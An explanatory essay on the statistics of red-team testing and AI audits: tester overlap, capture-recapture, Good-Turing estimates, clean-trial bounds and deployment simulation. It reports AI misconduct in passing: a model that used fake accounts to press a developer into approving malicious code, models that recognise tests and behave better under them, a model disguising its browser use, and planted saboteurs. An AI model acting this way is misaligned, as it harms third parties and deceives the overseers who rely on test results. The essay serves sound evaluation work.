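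Copies of one AI model are highly correlated. They differ only through chance and what happens in each conversation, so a situation that one copy would never think of will probably not occur to the others. Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of an automated attacker and found no new types of attack after about 20. Two security specialists with the same training may likewise both ignore a question about paracetamol.

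Testers from different backgrounds can still miss the same flaws if they share a briefing. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used models from three companies to audit 40 runs by AI research agents for cheating. All 120 verdicts were that the runs were clean. The auditors also recognised obvious cheating in known cases, so there was no sign that Claude was lenient towards other Claude models. But the auditing instructions listed four patterns of cheating from an earlier pilot, and the known cases came from the same pilot. If the 40 runs had contained a fifth pattern, all three auditors might have missed it.

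A briefing can affect AI auditors as it does people. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared auditors with and without background material and found that the material can change what an auditor gets a model to do. Giving every auditor the same material may therefore steer them all the same way.

Shared tools can have a similar effect. If both pharmacy testers use software that opens a new conversation for every question, neither will reach a fault that appears only in long conversations, no matter how differently the two testers think.

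Testers who differ only superficially may search in similar ways. Talokar and colleagues had their attacker carry out the same plans in six languages besides English, and this didn't consistently make the target agents easier to break. For the pharmacy, a Spanish speaker who follows the first tester's list might add less than an English-speaking nurse who writes her own. A nurse who speaks both languages would be better still, because the dosing fault appears only when a parent mixes them.

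### Sorting the finds

More testers also produce more false alarms, and their false alarms overlap less than the real flaws they find, because people can be wrong in many different ways. If ten AI investigators make ten guesses each, as AuditBench allowed, somebody may have to check 100 guesses. At 20 minutes each, that takes 33 hours, most of a 40-hour test. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a second audit that found 114 likely faults in 200 tasks. The benchmark's maintainers had confirmed some and were still working through the rest when the paper appeared.

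Counting only the flaws that at least two testers report would save time, but it would remove much of the reason for having several testers. In the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, this rule would have discarded 43 of the 93 problems, including more than a fifth of the severe ones. Checking whether someone else can reproduce a failure is usually a better filter. If one tester reports bad dosing advice, the report should count if a colleague can repeat the conversation and get the same advice.

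Averages can also hide a rare flaw, as they did with two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's audit. Treutlein and colleagues explain that every model in the audit, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the comparison, the auditing agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself. The human auditor found many of the incriminating conversations by reading those the agent had scored as most bizarre, not only those it had scored as sabotage.

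Another AI agent can do some of the sorting. In *DeepFact* (2026), three agents separately checked factual claims, and each then compared its verdicts with another agent's and settled the differences. In every pairing, the settled verdicts were more accurate than the other agent's original verdicts, even when the weaker agent settled the differences. But the results depended on the evidence the two agents had already gathered. An agent that sorts findings well still can't recover a flaw that no searcher found.

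The pharmacy chain should therefore give its extra 40 hours to someone unlike its first tester, perhaps a bilingual nurse if the first is a security specialist. Each would list risks and search alone for the first half of the week. They would then exchange notes, build on each other's findings and try to reproduce them. If the chain can only get a second security specialist with the same checklist, it might as well give the hours to the first, who already knows the system.

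## How can a team estimate what it missed, and what does a clean result prove?

If two testers search alone before they exchange notes, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose the pharmacy's security specialist finds 20 flaws, the nurse finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The nurse found half of the specialist's 20. If she also found half of the other flaws, her 15 are half of the total, so the chatbot has about 30. Together they found 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered.

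Ecologists estimate animal populations this way and call it capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks. For testers, the formula is

estimated total = (first tester's finds × second tester's finds) ÷ finds in common

Suppose the chatbot also had ten flaws that neither tester could reach, perhaps because they occur only when the pharmacy's stock system is down. The two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30. But the chatbot would have 40 flaws, and the testers would have missed 15 instead of five. Capture-recapture estimates only how many flaws testers like these could find.

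Flaws that are merely hard to find cause a similar error. Suppose a system has 40 flaws, and each of two testers has a 60% chance of finding each of the first 20 and a 2% chance of finding each of the rest. On average, each tester finds about 12 flaws, about seven of which the other also finds, so the formula estimates a total of about 21. Together the testers find about 18 different flaws and would conclude that three or four remain, when the real number is about 22.

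The estimate can also be too high, either because the testers divided the subjects between them and so share few finds, or because their lists include false alarms, which usually appear on only one list. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If the specialist and the nurse had shared eight flaws instead of ten, the formula would have left about ten undiscovered instead of five. The method is therefore better evidence that many flaws remain than that few do. If two testers cover the same ground and share few real flaws, they have probably missed many, but if they find mostly the same flaws, they may just have the same blind spots.

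### Planted flaws as a yardstick

The pharmacy chain could instead plant ten flaws in the testers' copy of the chatbot. If the testers report six of them, along with 18 natural flaws, they have found 60% of the planted flaws. If they found natural flaws at the same rate, there are 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 natural flaws in total, and 12 are still undiscovered. But with only ten planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so there could be between about 20 and 70 natural flaws.

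Planting more flaws would narrow that range, but it wouldn't make the planted flaws resemble natural ones. Detection rates in AuditBench varied so much between behaviours that it makes more sense to plant several kinds of flaw and calculate a detection rate for each.

A team can also test a search by checking whether it finds flaws that came to light in some other way, which takes no extra work to set up. After Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of four security incidents, the company searched far more widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

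That tests the search, but only on a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. All four also happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company, so they don't show how well the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

### Counting what turned up only once

The statistician I. J. Good published another method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next observation shows a kind of flaw not yet recorded:

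unseen mass ≈ kinds of flaw seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose the pharmacy's testers read 1,000 randomly chosen customer conversations and find nine kinds of flaw, four of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 4 ÷ 1,000, so about one further conversation in 250 should show a new kind of flaw.

The formula doesn't require knowing how many kinds of flaw there are. If a flaw appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the unseen mass. The chance of seeing it exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is very slightly larger than what the flaw adds to the unseen mass. This holds for every flaw, common or rare, so it also holds when both quantities are summed over all flaws.

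In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method from ecology into software testing, using fuzzers, programs that feed other software millions of semi-random inputs. In his analogy, each input is an animal, and each distinct path that an input takes through the software is a species. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week against a widely used image-reading program and found no crashes, so its operator would have had to use other clues to decide when to stop.

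| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

An operator who went by the last row would have thought discovery was slow after 12 hours, when it was still fast, and fast after 24 hours, when it had slowed to a tenth of the earlier rate. A crash would itself be a new path, so the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered crash is at most the estimated chance of a new path.

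Estimating the number of undiscovered paths is harder. A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, gave a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was too low. A program can have any number of extremely rare paths that don't show up in the counts and hardly affect the chance that the next input finds something new.

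The counts also depend on how people sort what they see. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for theorems thousands of times and used a smoothed version of Good-Turing to estimate how many it knows. They first had to merge different names for the same theorem. Testers have to do the same with flaws. If one tester reports that the chatbot recommends doses too soon and another reports that it ignores earlier doses, filing the reports separately records two kinds of flaw seen once each, when there should be one kind seen twice.

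### The next input and the next customer

Böhme says his estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A company about to release a product cares more about what its users will do, because ten faults behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same fraction to reports from real users who try a product before its release. Of all the encounters these users have with defects, the share involving a defect seen only once is an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has seen.

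The bound holds on average but not in every sample. In one simulation, software had 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen mass averaged 27.7%, so the estimate was slightly high on average, as intended. But it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

With 100 encounters the bound held in 89% of samples, but in about that many samples all 20 bugs had already turned up, so any estimate would have been high enough. When one bug was still missing, the bound would have held only if at least five others had appeared exactly once, which almost never happens that late. So it failed in nearly all the samples where a bug was still missing. A team has only one sample and should treat the figure as an estimate. Statisticians have derived wider bounds that hold with high probability in any one sample.

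The method also requires a record of every encounter with a bug, including repeats. If the team lists each bug only once, every bug looks like a one-off and the estimated unseen mass is 100%. To estimate the risk per conversation, the team must count the harmless conversations too. Because repairs can expose faults that the old ones masked, the team should restart the count with each repaired version.

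A red-teamer's log breaks the assumptions more seriously, because she looks where she expects flaws instead of sampling customer conversations at random, and each conversation depends on what she learned from the last. She also reproduces the flaws she finds, which is good practice but distorts the estimate. Suppose she has seen four kinds of flaw once each in 200 conversations, for an estimate of 2%. If she then reproduces each one twice, she has 208 conversations and no kind seen only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though she has searched nowhere new.

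Leaving out the repeats fixes that error. The result is then a rough guide to whether the same tester, working the same way, is likely to find something new soon, but it doesn't estimate the chance that a customer will.

### What 299 clean trials exclude

Capture-recapture and Good-Turing both need some finds to work with. When a test ends with none, the team can still calculate how high the failure rate could be. If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, that chance has to be below 5%:

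0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The testers therefore need 299 clean conversations. For a small rate p, the number needed is close to 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations.

The 95% means that a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass 299 trials in a row less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the tested chatbot is 95% likely to have a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

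*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change such a belief, using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a clean result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of a popular public set called AdvBench, and suppose that an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The ratio for a clean result is

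(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44% instead of 50%. If the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07, and the chance falls from 50% to 7%. A clean result from a test of this size is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

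At the higher rates, even one failure in 520 is reassuring, because an unsafe system would have produced about five and an acceptable one between two and three. At the lower rates, one failure raises the chance that the system is unsafe to about 61%.

| Failure rate in question | Clean trials to exclude it at 95% confidence | Clean trials to cut its odds tenfold | Clean trials to cut its odds a hundredfold |
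|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last two columns compare each rate with a rate half as high. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every column of the first row but no column of the second.

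All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are in test sets. Suppose the pharmacy's testers write 12 basic conversations and make 25 variations of each. If the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 88 independent ones. A clean result then rules out only failure rates above about 3.4%, instead of 1%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but clustering always weakens a clean result.

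### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A skilled red-teamer can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that her whole campaign finds a serious failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. If n separate campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

| Success against an unsafe system | Success against an acceptable system | Clean campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is unsafe, if it was 50% before |
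|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 | 50% |

Kaur chose these success rates only as illustrations. All four rows have the same 90% success rate against unsafe systems, but one clean campaign in the first row is stronger evidence than five in the third. A tester who counts every clumsy answer as a failure will fail nearly every chatbot, good or bad, so a pass means little. A high attack success rate, the number red-teamers most often report, doesn't show whether a test has this problem.

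Each campaign counts as one trial here. An expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again from scratch.

To measure q₁, the team has to test its method on a system known to have the flaw, such as one where the flaw was planted. AuditBench's agents found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. If an auditor with that detection rate never raised false alarms, a clean audit would have a ratio of 0.645 and would lower a 50% suspicion of a flaw only to 39%. Measuring q₀ is harder because the team needs a system it can be sure is acceptable.

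### When the model can tell that it's a test

These calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose a model would fail in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 10,000, and it has a 97% chance of passing 299 trials, compared with 5% if it behaved as it does in use. Adding trials helps very little. Kaur points out that if a model switches to a single cautious policy once it suspects a test, all its clean answers are evidence about that one switch.

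Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of standard test, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

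A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. These appeared in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations. A model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so the true shares may be higher.

A team that does only a few test runs can miss a frequent problem. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At that rate, a team that stopped after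 five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Counting clean runs can't settle this, because both explanations predict them.

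Training can cause a similar problem even if the model doesn't recognize a particular test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI does this with what it calls Deployment Simulation. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of the known kinds.

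This removes most of the cues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, about the same rate as for real ones. This method also comes much closer to the random draws from real use that Good-Turing and the 299 trials require, because nobody has to guess what users will ask.

The simulation's forecasts can also be checked against real use. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and a behaviour's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times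 and the older method seven times.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was that the simulated set-up differed from the real one, and OpenAI has since fixed what it thinks was the main difference.

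The pharmacy chain could replay its own records in the same way. Suppose it has 100,000 conversations, and one in 20,000, or five in total, involves a parent who mixes languages and mentions an earlier dose. If the dosing fault appears one time in five, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five replies shows it, even though nobody at the chain has thought of bilingual parents. The reviewer, human or automated, would still have to recognise the bad advice.

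The method will miss rarer flaws. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

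Outside testers rarely have a company's records, but they can use public ones. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they were based on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they were based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### What METR thought an audit could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on clean results to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The report gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the details of how these models were trained, and the company's alignment tests.

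The four reasons support each other less than they seem to. Good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have caught misalignment, and both are undermined if a model can recognise tests. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

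In Kaur's terms, nobody knew q₁ for Anthropic's alignment tests, so nobody could say how strong the evidence from a clean result was. METR's main reason for reassurance, limited capability, doesn't depend on knowing q₁, but it does depend on models not hiding what they can do. It also weakens if the next model is more capable, even if every alignment test comes back clean again.

The review was itself a limited audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but not a flaw that the company's own tests missed. The internal version did contain examples, withheld from the public, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

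METR had much deeper access when it reviewed another part of the same report in November, the section on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An audit may therefore support the claim that risk is low today without supporting the claim that a threshold has not been crossed.

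### When to stop

A tester should continue for another day if the harm she expects to prevent outweighs the delay. To estimate that harm, she takes each flaw that might remain and multiplies the chance that it exists, the chance that she would find it with another day of testing if it does, and the harm avoided by finding it before launch. She then adds the results.

Suppose the pharmacy's tester has finished her 40-hour plan. Leaving out repeats, four kinds of minor flaw appeared exactly once in her 140 conversations. Another day of 40 conversations should therefore find 40 × 4 ÷ 140 ≈ 1.1 new kinds. The chain estimates that finding a minor flaw before launch saves $3,000. It also estimates a 5% chance that a dangerous dosing fault remains, which would cost the chain and its customers $1 million. If each conversation again has a 2% chance of revealing that fault, a day of testing has a 55%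 chance of finding it. Each day of delay costs $10,000.

| Extra day | Chance that the dangerous fault exists | Expected value of finding it | Expected value of minor finds, at most | Worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $27,700 | $3,400 | Yes |
| Second, if the first was clean | 2.3% | $12,700 | $3,400 | Yes |
| Third, if both were clean | 1.0% | $5,700 | $3,400 | No |

She should test for two more days and then stop if she has found nothing dangerous. If only minor flaws mattered, she should have stopped already. If she found a dangerous flaw on either day, the chain would have to fix it and test again, and might also raise its estimate of how many more there are.

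The rule can also lead her to stop searching when the chatbot isn't safe. If each conversation had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, a day's search would be worth about $2,000, and she should stop at once. But the chance of a $1 million disaster would still be about 5%, so stopping the search doesn't mean the chatbot is ready to launch. The chain might look for a better way to find the fault, or have the chatbot refer every question about children's doses to a pharmacist.

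Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe were O before the test, the company should release it only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ (L × O). For a regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds, the ratio has to be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean trials if the worrying failure rate is 1%, which is feasible, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%, which is far more than in any of the eight test sets she examined.

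Both rules depend on guesses that a developer in a hurry could easily skew. The chain should write down its costs and starting odds before the test begins, when nobody yet knows which numbers would allow a Friday launch.

### What a report should disclose

Companies often leave out the numbers readers need for these calculations. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harmful behaviour that included exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact numbers can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, gave four failures in 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, and the document didn't give the share of answers that were harmful.

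A useful report on a red-team test or audit would include:

- the exact version tested, with its tools, settings and safeguards
- who did the testing, how many hours they actually spent searching, and what access they asked for and didn't get
- the risks listed before the test, including any that nobody got round to trying
- the number of trials and failures for each risk, and whether a trial is a message, a conversation or a whole campaign
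- how many trials were repeats or variations of one another
- for each clean result, the highest failure rate that it leaves open
- how often the same method found known flaws, and how often it raised false alarms on sound systems
- any sign that the model recognised the test
- odd behaviour that testers noticed but couldn't explain or reproduce
- why the testers stopped, and whether they had chosen the rule in advance
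- who could edit or block the report, whether anyone did, and which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see

METR's heavily redacted November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a good model for the last item because it includes a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss.

After the original 40-hour plan, an honest entry about dosing in the pharmacy's report might say that one tester held 40 conversations about medicines, all in English, and saw no dangerous advice. If those conversations were independent, the result rules out a failure rate above about 7% in similar conversations, but it sets no limit on the rate for parents who mix English with Spanish.
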